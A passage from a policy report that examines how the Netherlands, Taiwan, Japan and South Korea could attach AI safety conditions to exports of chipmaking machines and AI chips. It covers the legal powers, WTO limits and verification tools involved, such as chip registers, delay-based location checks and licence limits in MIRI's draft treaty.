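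Better algorithms would also make up for some of the missing chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, a fixed set of chips could do the work of 2.8 times as many chips after a year. A developer that would otherwise have multiplied its effective compute by about 7 in a year (2.5 times from chips and 2.8 from algorithms) would still multiply it by 2.8 without new chips. The true figure would probably be lower, because researchers would have less compute for testing new algorithms.

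A supply cut-off may hurt the running of AI models more than these calculations suggest. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew by 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew by 2.6 times. Newer chips do more arithmetic and also move data faster, but a count of H100-equivalents leaves out the gain from faster data movement. If a company earns its money by serving agents to millions of customers, a cut-off might affect that business before it affects the company's research.

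### Substitutes for the missing supply

China has prepared most thoroughly for a loss of DUV machines. Its chipmakers, including the memory makers with their three-year stockpile, bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. They had time to do so because the controls were slow and partial. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States reportedly agreed on restrictions in January 2023, but the Dutch rules did not cover the full range of advanced immersion machines until September 2024. Chinese buyers took 70% of ASML's immersion machines in 2024.

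In an American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the roughly 90 immersion machines China bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers. Their calculation starts from a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million exposures per machine per year, which assumes that the machines never stop, and many of them make memory or ordinary chips instead. China is still a small producer despite this stockpile. Fedasiuk and Torres put its output at only 1–2% of the US-led industry's capacity, and estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. China appears to have enough machines for the next few years but to be held back by low yields and shortages of memory and packaging. SMIC is also testing a Chinese-built immersion machine, which could eventually replace some imports.

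A Chinese EUV machine would matter much more, but it is further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial EUV chips. China may need less time because it can copy a design that is known to work, but it would still have to build dozens of reliable machines after the first one succeeded. DUV stockpiles that last until about 2029 would cover much of the wait.

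American developers would mainly need a replacement for TSMC's factories in Taiwan. TSMC began volume production in Arizona in late 2024 on its 4-nanometre process, the generation that Nvidia's Blackwell processors use, and has scheduled 3-nanometre production there for 2027. It says Arizona will eventually have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips. The Arizona factories would keep some supply going but could not replace Taiwan within the next two or three years. Intel and Samsung could take some orders, but a chip designer usually has to adapt its design to another foundry's process, which can take a year or more. More factories in the United States would not reduce American dependence on ASML, because they would also need its EUV machines.

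Other ways of printing chips might weaken ASML's position. Canon sells a nanoimprint machine, which stamps the pattern into the resist instead of projecting it with light, and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024. No chipmaker is known to use it to make AI processors in volume. Substrate, an American start-up, announced an X-ray lithography machine in October 2025 and said it hoped to make chips by 2028, but it had shown only test patterns. Neither machine is likely to replace many EUV machines before 2030.

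### A threat made late in a race

These delays change the damage D that a buyer weighs against what it would lose by complying. Suppose a developer is a year from completing a system that it believes will put it far ahead of its rivals. Refusing to sell EUV machines to its suppliers would do it almost no harm within that year, even if the refusal were certain. Withdrawing service might begin to hurt it near the end of the year. Only cutting off finished chips or memory would hurt it early enough to leave much time to reconsider, and by then it might already have the compute it needed.

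A holder that relies on withholding chipmaking machines therefore has to act early, probably before clear evidence of danger, which makes it harder to persuade voters and allies to accept the cost. Early action also gives buyers more time to find substitutes, as China's purchases of DUV machines showed. The Netherlands could reduce this problem by putting the condition into licences from the start, while the buyer is still planning its factory and has not yet spent most of the money, as is the case with Terafab.

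Stopping shipments of finished chips has the advantage of being quick to reverse. If TSMC continued production during a three-month embargo, it could store the processors and ship them as soon as the developer accepted the condition. The developer would then recover most of the lost compute within months, so it would benefit soon after complying. A fab that had missed a year of EUV deliveries would recover much more slowly, because it would have to compete with other customers for ASML's limited output.

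## The legal powers of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to attach conditions

To impose a supply condition, a government needs a law that lets it require a licence for the goods, refuse it on suitable grounds, and attach terms that still apply after delivery. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all have export-control laws, but lawmakers wrote them mainly to keep weapons technology from adversaries. Using these laws to set conditions on how a distant company trains AI models would go beyond that purpose in all four places, and much further in some than in others.

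### What a Dutch licence can require

Dutch controls rest on EU Regulation 2021/821, which covers dual-use items (goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses). Items in its Annex I need an export licence in every member state. Article 9 lets a member state ban exports of other dual-use items, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security, including preventing terrorism, or because of human rights concerns. Nineteen member states have adopted such measures, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026).

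The Dutch government used Article 9 in June 2023, after talks with Washington, to control chipmaking equipment. The order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, prohibits exports of the listed equipment without a licence from the trade minister. The exporter must name the final destination and the end user, and customs officials can ask for the sales contract and a statement of end use. The minister can attach conditions to the licence, and can withdraw it if the exporter breaks them or for reasons of foreign and security policy. The order's wording therefore allows a continuing condition, but according to the explanatory note, conditions are expected mainly where officials need more assurance that the goods will reach the stated destination and that the buyer will use them properly there. A condition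 requiring reports on AI safety tests would serve a very different purpose.

EUV machines need a licence under Annex I of the regulation. They are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among several dozen states (van der Lugt, 2024, *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*), and Annex I incorporates that list. In November 2025 the EU also moved part of the Dutch list, including one class of lithography machine, into Annex I (Staatscourant, 2025, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*). Some less accurate immersion machines stayed on the national list. For Annex I goods, Article 15 requires the national authority to consider everything relevant, including foreign policy, security and the intended end use. The Dutch government could therefore refuse Terafab an EUV machine without relying on Article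 9.

Intel already runs EUV machines in Ireland. If it made Terafab's chips there, ASML could deliver more machines without an export licence, because Ireland is in the EU. The Netherlands can require a licence for an individual transfer to another member state only when the goods are going on to a destination outside the EU. The Dutch government also has only partial control over servicing. It can stop specially designed replacement parts at the border, because the order covers them, but its powers over technical assistance, the work done by engineers, mainly concern weapons.

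### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a comparison for the think tank CSIS, Allen and Goldston (2025) found that American allies can generally put chips and chipmaking equipment on a control list, but have much weaker powers than the United States over particular end users, end uses and services.

| Holder | Who grants the licence | Can it add goods to its list alone? | Can it keep a list of restricted end users? |
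|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Foreign ministry | Yes | Only through sanctions |
| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Yes | Yes, for weapons and some military risks |
| South Korea | Trade ministry | Probably not | Yes, based on UN sanctions |
| Taiwan | International Trade Administration | Yes | Yes |

For goods that already need a licence, the last column matters less than it seems to. The Dutch ministry considers the end user in every application, so it could refuse exports to Terafab without a list of banned companies.

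Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires licences for listed goods under Article 48 and for listed technology under Article 25. The government can add goods to the list on its own if it considers that exporting them would obstruct international peace and security. It used this power in 2023 for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The act allows conditions on a licence, but they must be the minimum needed to ensure that the exporter does what the licence permits. Requiring a promise about the end use of a coating machine would probably pass that test, but capping AI training by customers of the chipmaker that buys the machine probably would not.

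South Korea has the least freedom to act alone. Its Foreign Trade Act used to let the trade ministry control only goods that the international export-control regimes had agreed on. A 2024 amendment added goods covered by "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which might let South Korea join a small group of countries but does not clearly let it act before others do. When the United States extended its own controls to HBM in December 2024, it judged that South Korea had no equivalent controls. South Korea's industrial technology law requires approval to export 76 technologies, but it protects know-how rather than finished memory, so it might help the government stop SK Hynix from moving an HBM process abroad but not from shipping HBM.

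Taiwan is in a better position to attach conditions. Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export strategic high-tech goods, on grounds of national security and international cooperation. The exporter must declare the use and the end user truthfully and may not change either without permission, so the law already imposes a continuing duty. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted end users. Three months earlier, Allen and Goldston had written that no US ally had publicly put end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies. Taiwan's National Security Act protects the processes for making chips at 14 nanometres and below, but it is of little use for setting terms on a sale of processors.

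General administrative law in South Korea and Taiwan allows an agency to attach conditions to a permit that it has discretion to refuse, if the conditions relate to the permit's purpose. The legality of a safety condition would therefore depend on whether a court saw AI safety as part of the purpose of export control.

All four governments can also block exports of some unlisted goods because of their intended use, but these end-use controls rarely go beyond weapons and military purposes. They come from four international regimes intended mainly to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The United States went further in October 2022 by restricting goods for use in making advanced chips in China. The main European exception covers surveillance technology that may be used for repression, and Allen and Goldston describe that power as untested. Adding items to the control list of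 the Wassenaar Arrangement, one of the four regimes, requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years.

### Whether AI risk counts as public security

The explanatory note to the 2023 order partly explains what the Dutch government means by public security. It cites advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction, international peace and stability, and, more loosely, long-term consequences for the security of the Netherlands and its allies. The EU's Court of Justice also read the term broadly in *Werner* and *Leifer* (1995), two German cases about an industrial furnace for Libya and chemicals for Iraq. It held that public security includes external security, and that a risk of serious disturbance to foreign relations or to the peaceful coexistence of nations can threaten it.

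On that reading, a condition aimed at AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon would probably qualify. The government would again be arguing that a machine might contribute to a weapon, though with more steps between the two. A condition aimed at the loss of human control over an AI system would be harder to defend. The damage could be at least as great, but experts disagree about how likely it is, and EU courts generally require a genuine and sufficiently serious threat before they let a state restrict trade. Ministers would need evidence of the danger and a convincing explanation of how a condition on ASML's exports would reduce it.

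The proposal in *De Volkskrant* probably goes further than the law allows. The requirement "peaceful" easily fits the legal grounds for conditions, and "safe" fits if it means preventing catastrophes. "Under democratic control" might count as a human rights condition if the buyer's systems were used for repression, but not merely because one billionaire owned them. "Sustainable" fits neither ground. Dutch administrative law also forbids an authority to use a power for any purpose other than the one it was granted for. ASML could challenge a condition in court, and its case would be stronger if ministers had said they wanted a bargaining chip.

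A new Dutch ministerial order could name AI risks, and it could take effect quickly, as the 2023 order did two months after publication. But an order cannot widen Article 9, so the EU would have to amend the regulation to go beyond public security and human rights. It could model the amendment on the existing control on surveillance technology, and require a licence for equipment or chips intended for training very large models without specified safety tests. This might take years, since the Commission proposed the surveillance control in 2016 and it became law in 2021. South Korea would need a different amendment, to let it list HBM without waiting for other countries.

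### Passing the duty down the chain

Even with a sound legal basis for a condition, the Netherlands would have to reach the AI developer through ASML's customers. An export licence binds ASML, which can bind the chipmaker through its sales contract, but Dutch law gives the government no power over the later sales that supply the developer with processors. Allen and Goldston found that no American ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to claim control over foreign goods made with its technology.

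The government could try to close the gap by contract. A condition in ASML's licence might read:

> ASML may deliver this machine only to a chipmaker that agrees:
>
> 1. to sell AI processors from any factory using the machine only to customers that accept these terms;
> 2. to make those customers impose the same terms on anyone who buys, leases or rents the processors;
> 3. to ensure through those terms that any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of compute reports its safety tests to a named inspector;
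> 4. to stop supplying a customer within 30 days if the inspector finds that the customer, or anyone it supplies, has broken the terms.

Since March 2024, EU sanctions rules have required a simpler clause, in which exporters of certain sensitive goods forbid their buyers to re-export the goods to Russia. Under the Commission's model clause, buyers also agree to do their best to prevent resellers from getting around the ban. The AI clause would go further than banning shipments to one country, because it would require years of good conduct from a company that ASML has never dealt with. The Russia rule also exempts sales to partner countries such as the United States, where the AI clause would matter most.

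The AI clause could fail at the first sale if the chipmaker refused to sign. The clause covers whole factories because each wafer passes through many machines, and nobody could sensibly separate the processors made with the newly licensed machine from the rest. A chipmaker could still avoid the clause by moving its AI orders to a factory that had bought all its machines earlier.

Companies further down the supply chain are bound only by conditions they have agreed to. The same problem arises in Dutch property sales, where a *kettingbeding* (chain clause) obliges each buyer to impose a duty on the next. If one seller leaves the clause out, later buyers are generally not bound, and the usual remedy is a penalty against that seller. If chip sales used such a clause, Nvidia might leave it out and treat the penalty as a business expense. A developer could also avoid the clause by renting older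 processors that were never subject to it.

The conditions would be hard to enforce even if every party signed. ASML would be reluctant to sue TSMC, one of its most important customers. A Dutch contract can give the state its own right to enforce a term, but an American court would still have to enforce any judgment against a Californian developer. The US government might also forbid American companies to comply, much as the EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. The Netherlands could withhold TSMC's next machine, but that would punish TSMC for a developer's breach.

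Terafab would avoid much of this difficulty if it made processors for Musk's own AI company, because the chain would then be only one or two contracts long. Taiwan would also need fewer links than the Netherlands, because its licence would apply to the processor itself and could name the company that would use it.

### Limits under world trade law

If the Netherlands refused a licence, the buyer's government could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibits most export restrictions other than duties and taxes, including licensing that leaves officials free to refuse. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan's monitoring of chip export prices and its delays in issuing export licences, although Japan had not formally banned exports.

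The Netherlands would then need an exception. Article XXI allows action that a country considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain situations, such as trade that supplies a military establishment or an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies. A 2019 panel on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit traffic disagreed and made its own decision on whether an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs. The Netherlands would struggle to present a possible future disaster caused by an American company's AI model as an emergency in its relations with the United States. The provision on military supplies might fit better if the developer sold its models to armed forces.

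Article XX, which allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, may suit a safety condition better. It does not permit arbitrary discrimination between countries, so the condition would have to apply equally to American, Chinese and European developers. The Dutch government already describes its export policy as country-neutral (*Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). A duty on all developers above a compute threshold, whatever their country, would be consistent with that policy.

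In practice, trade law probably constrains governments less than these rules suggest. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a losing country can often block a final ruling by appealing. China filed a WTO complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, but the United States still tightened them. The EU and China have agreed on a substitute appeal procedure, which makes a final ruling against the Netherlands more likely if China brings a case. The United States has not joined that procedure and would probably respond to a Dutch condition with tariffs long before a WTO panel ruled.

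### The Hague and Brussels

Trade policy is the EU's responsibility, and *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) cites the EU's trade powers as its legal basis. In *Werner* and *Leifer*, the EU's Court of Justice held that export controls fall under those powers even when their aim is security. The Netherlands can therefore restrict exports only as far as EU law allows, but the regulation leaves most decisions to national governments. Allen and Goldston point out that a member state could approve every application for a listed item, and that the Commission neither processes applications nor prosecutes violations. The Commission could not force the Netherlands to impose a safety condition, though it could take the Dutch government to court over a condition that went beyond what the regulation allows.

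Van der Lugt accepts that export control is a national matter, but argues that American pressure on ASML became a trade dispute, and therefore a matter for the EU, when the United States extended its own rules to ASML's older machines. The same reasoning could be used against a Dutch safety condition. If ministers presented the condition as a way to bargain with the United States over AI, it would look much more like trade policy, which they cannot conduct alone.

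Washington would find it harder to punish a condition imposed by the whole EU, but the EU would take longer to agree on one. CEPA's *Export Controls* notes that the EU needs consensus among its 27 members and takes about a year to update its control list. EU sanctions could name a particular company, but they require unanimity.

Article 10 of the EU dual-use regulation gives a few member states a quicker way to cooperate. Once one member state lists an item nationally, another can require a licence for it by telling an exporter that the item's intended use raises public security or human rights concerns, according to Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force*. Germany could use this to stop a supplier from sending lithography parts on the Dutch list directly to a buyer that the Netherlands had refused.

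## Which AI safety commitments a supply condition can enforce

Even a lawful licence condition gives little leverage if nobody can tell whether the buyer is keeping it. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but most AI safety proposals concern what developers do with the chips, which is much harder to check.

A holder can enforce a commitment by withholding supply only if the commitment passes four tests. Outsiders must be able to observe whether the buyer complies. They must be able to trace a breach to a particular buyer, because otherwise the holder would have to cut off innocent customers too. They must find the breach before it causes the harm the commitment is supposed to prevent. The holder must also still have something to withhold that will affect the buyer in time.

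The last two tests depend on timing. Let F be the time it takes to find a breach, W the time before a cut-off starts to hurt, and H the time between the breach and the harm. The holder can prevent the harm only if

F + W < H

W is a few weeks or months for finished chips and about a year for new chipmaking machines. A cut-off that comes too late to prevent the harm might still deter a buyer that expects to need more chips afterwards.

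The ratings below are judgements based on the checking methods available at the end of 2026. They assume that the holder can withhold finished chips and name the developer in the licence, as Taiwan could. A country that controls only chipmaking machines would get lower ratings in the last column.

| Commitment | Can outsiders observe compliance? | Can they trace a breach to a buyer? | Would they find it before the harm? | Could the holder act in time? |
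|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chip holdings and locations | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| No resale to unlisted users | Chips mostly, rented computing partly | Usually | Sometimes | Usually |
| Reporting large training runs | Partly | Yes, in known data centres | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| A ceiling on training compute | Partly | Yes, in known data centres | Only with constant monitoring | Rarely |
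| Outside evaluation before release | Yes for public releases, no for internal use | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Security of model weights | Protective measures yes, theft rarely | Yes | Only if they find weak security before a theft | Not after a theft |
| Limits on military use | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Limits on using AI to automate AI research | Barely | Yes, if they find it | Rarely | Rarely |

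### Why promises about chips are easier to enforce

A supply condition can best enforce a commitment to declare chip holdings. The chips are expensive physical objects with serial numbers, and a large data centre uses too much electricity to hide easily. A false declaration does little harm by itself, so inspectors have some time to find it. The developer usually wants the next shipment, which whoever controls the supply can stop.

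A ban on resale is nearly as easy to enforce when the chips are physically moved. It is harder to enforce when a company rents out their computing power, because a chip in Malaysia can serve a customer in Shanghai. The US Commerce Department has tried to address this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), data centre operators may need a licence to provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, even from chips already installed. The rule is a precedent for conditions that continue after delivery, although it restricts who uses the chips, not what they use them to train. It also relies on operators to recognise when a Chinese company is behind a foreign subsidiary or a shell company.

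Training rules are harder to enforce because a large data centre can break one very quickly. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ of them a second. The 300,000 H100-equivalents in xAI's Colossus 1 data centre could therefore do about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

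10²⁶ ÷ (1.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 830,000 seconds

or just under ten days. An inspector who came once a month could miss the entire run. That would matter less for a reporting duty, since the developer may spend months refining and testing the model before release. It would matter much more for a ceiling, because the forbidden model would already exist. Stopping the next shipment of chips wouldn't remove it.

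Outside evaluation before release looks easier to enforce, because releases are public. A licensing office could ask for a certificate from an approved evaluator, and some developers volunteered for closer outside scrutiny in 2026. But a developer can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. The office would also have to decide what counts as a good evaluation, which export-control officials aren't specifically trained to do.

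Whoever controls the chip supply can enforce measures to protect model weights (the numbers that encode a trained model), but cannot guarantee that the weights stay secure. Auditors can check who has access to the weights and how the developer stores them. A thief who gets past these protections could copy the whole model onto a one-terabyte drive, which holds a trillion weights at one byte each. Cutting off the developer's chips after a theft would punish the victim without disabling the stolen copy.

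Supply conditions mostly can't enforce limits on military use, because violations are hard to detect. Whoever controls chip supply can refuse to sell to a named military organisation, as export officials already do. But armed forces can also buy access to a commercial model, and they may run it in classified facilities where foreign inspectors would not be welcome. The same model might be used both to summarise supply records and to select targets, and the chips would behave much the same in either case.

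A limit on using AI to automate AI research is probably the hardest of the eight to enforce. Much of that research consists of AI agents writing code and running small experiments, which looks a lot like ordinary commercial work from outside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, proposes a treaty with unusually strict chip monitoring. Even that treaty relies on legal bans to restrict dangerous research, with interviews and whistleblowers to uncover violations. A supplier could demand that a developer protect whistleblowers, but it would still depend on someone coming forward.

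### Chip registers and inspections

The manufacturer or designer starts a chip register by recording each chip's identity and first buyer. Later owners report every sale, move or disposal. Taiwan could build a good register of new processors because TSMC makes most of them. Registering processors already sold would be much harder, since there are millions of them around the world.

Sellers keep their own records, but no government is known to have a complete register of AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would allow one for exported chips. The version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let the Commerce Department record each chip's location and current end user, and require companies to supply the information. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory because a future treaty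 could use it. Her argument is sensible even if a treaty is not close, because reconstructing years of sales later would cost far more.

Inspectors can then compare the register with the chips on site. They don't need to check every one. If a share f of the declared chips is missing and inspectors choose n chips at random from a large data centre, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

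If 1% of the chips are missing, checking a sample of 300 will reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. This works only if the operator cannot replace the missing chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman objects that the bill's "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, unlike some nuclear inspections.

Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which smugglers allegedly tried to fool inspectors by staging dummy servers in a warehouse and using hair dryers to remove and attach labels. Inspectors could catch that trick by verifying each sampled chip's identity with its built-in cryptographic key, which a label or an empty casing lacks. On-site inspection is the most mature of the checking methods, but it needs trained staff and the host country's permission, so the United States could defeat it by refusing to admit Dutch or Taiwanese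 inspectors.

### Location checks by signal delay

Between inspections, a chip can provide evidence of where it is by answering a message over the internet. The check has four steps:

1. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it immediately.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and measures how long the round trip took.
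4. Other landmarks repeat the measurement, and the chip must be somewhere within range of all of them.

The distance limit comes from the speed of light, c. If the round trip takes time t, the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 150 km. According to an engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, internet signals travel at only about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the maximum distance to about 100 km. Indirect cables and network equipment add delay, so the chip is usually closer still.

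An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light. Satellite positioning lacks this protection. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals are easy to fake and often cannot get through the walls of a data centre.

*Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, calls delay-based methods complex and often unreliable for finding a precise location. Export controls usually require less precision. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it is within 750 km of that server and cannot be in China. Precision matters more near a border, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests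 using past measurements from each landmark to estimate a chip's most likely location. The Center also objects that even a correct location in Singapore does not show whether Google or a Chinese shell company is using the chip, and this objection is harder to answer.

The secret key is another weak point, because someone who extracted it could put it in a different device near the landmark and send the real chip elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

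Location checks were moving from prototype to commercial use by the end of 2026. The 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated them highly feasible but estimated a lead time of two to four years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a rudimentary working version for the H100 and says Nvidia was developing its own, based on communication delays between the chip and Nvidia-run servers. A foreign government would have to trust those servers or arrange to run its own.

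The American chip industry was more doubtful in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Two and a half weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible,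 but one could still argue that a determined smuggler could defeat it.

### Usage records from chips

Fleet Intelligence also gives some idea of how usage records might work. An open-source program on each server collects readings from the chips and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the system can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Nvidia says the system covers more than 100,000 processors, a small fraction of the world's stock. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will apply or exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

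A safety inspector would want to use records of chip activity to detect large training runs. Thousands of chips that are heavily used for weeks and constantly exchange data might indicate one. The inspector would then add up the operations and compare the total with the developer's report. But an owner who controls the server could falsify the readings or split a run into pieces that look unrelated. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model generates a lot of text while it learns. Routine monitoring of chips is commercially available, but reliably identifying training that the operator is trying to hide remains a research problem.

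Usage records may therefore be more useful for checking what an honest developer reports than for catching a dishonest one. They could still make cheating harder, especially if inspectors also check electricity bills and interview staff.

### Expiring licences and the danger of remote shut-off

An expiring licence would stop a developer from using chips it already has, which withholding new chips doesn't do. In January 2024, RAND, an American research institute, proposed licences that each allow a chip to do a fixed amount of processing. The chip counts its processing and needs a new licence when it reaches the limit. A regulator could refuse renewal to a developer that had broken its promises, and the developer's chips would stop working when their existing licences ran out. RAND also proposed limiting which chips can communicate with each other. This could prevent owners from combining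 small groups of chips into a large training cluster.

No government requires such licences for AI chips, and current hardware may not be secure enough for them. The 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says some chips, including the H100, appear to have protection against reinstalling older control software, but casts doubt on whether it is strong enough. Secure licensing might therefore require new chips, and developers would still have millions of older chips without it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early account of the idea from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also treats remote locking as something for the future.

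The main objection is that anyone who gained control of the licensing system could shut down the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that an attacker might disable hospitals or infrastructure that depend on them. It cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while letting the government listen in. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T found a flaw that the Center describes as allowing unauthorised access. But Blaze's paper, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed how users could encrypt their messages and keep the government out. The case is therefore better evidence that users can evade a built-in control than that an outsider can take it over.

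A takeover is still a real danger, and the danger grows with the number of chips that depend on one set of keys. Engineers could reduce it by requiring several independent parties to approve each shut-off, or by slowing a chip down instead of stopping it. But both measures would also make it harder for a key holder to act quickly. In any case, Nvidia would probably have to build the system and issue the keys, and the US government is unlikely to let a Dutch or Taiwanese ministry decide whether American data centres can keep running.

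### The compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI published its draft treaty in November 2025, and it shows how much monitoring a real ceiling on training might need. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its rules for training are:

| Training compute | Rule |
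|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by current standards. The draft estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Colossus 1 could reach the limit in under two and a half hours.

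To enforce these limits, coalition members would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of chips in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. Small unapproved runs would therefore remain feasible, but a prohibited run would be impractical on a single legal cluster. Someone who secretly connected 100 such clusters, with about $50 million of chips, could in theory reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, though slow connections between the sites would lengthen the run considerably.

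Inspectors would first determine whether a facility was training new models or running existing ones. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to the chips, and hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in them could later reduce the number of inspections. Given the state of that hardware, inspectors might have to stay for a long time. The thresholds would probably have to fall, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same compute.

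The draft treaty depends on cooperation between the United States and China, and it acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist. Supply conditions would be a means of enforcement, since the draft includes export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them. It also allows states with "specific leverage over AI development" to join the executive council later. The Netherlands or Taiwan might use that provision to trade control over supply for a role in governing the treaty, which would be more realistic than trying to enforce the ceiling alone.

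### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to attaching security terms to chip exports worldwide in January 2025, when the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided countries into three groups (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off, and most of the world fell in between.

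A company in the middle group could import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Each country in that group could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States. Data centre companies could exceed the caps if they met strict security standards and reported extensively. Trusted American cloud companies had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States, and could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. The rule also controlled the weights of models trained on very large clusters. Companies could not store these weights in embargoed countries, and could export them only to organisations headquartered in close allies, under strict cybersecurity rules.

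These terms did fairly well on the four tests because they mostly concerned the number, location and protection of chips and weights. They also applied directly to the companies running the data centres, so the government didn't have to pass a duty down a chain of contracts. However, they set no safety standard for training, even though 50,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months at the speed assumed earlier.

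The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule, just before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. India, Israel and other partners had already complained. Since the rule never took full effect, nobody knows how well its security terms would have worked. But a smaller country that controls chip supply should expect similar complaints, and it would have less power to ignore them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubted that Washington had enough officials to negotiate separate chip deals with dozens of governments, and the Dutch foreign ministry would have fewer.

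### The Chip Security Act

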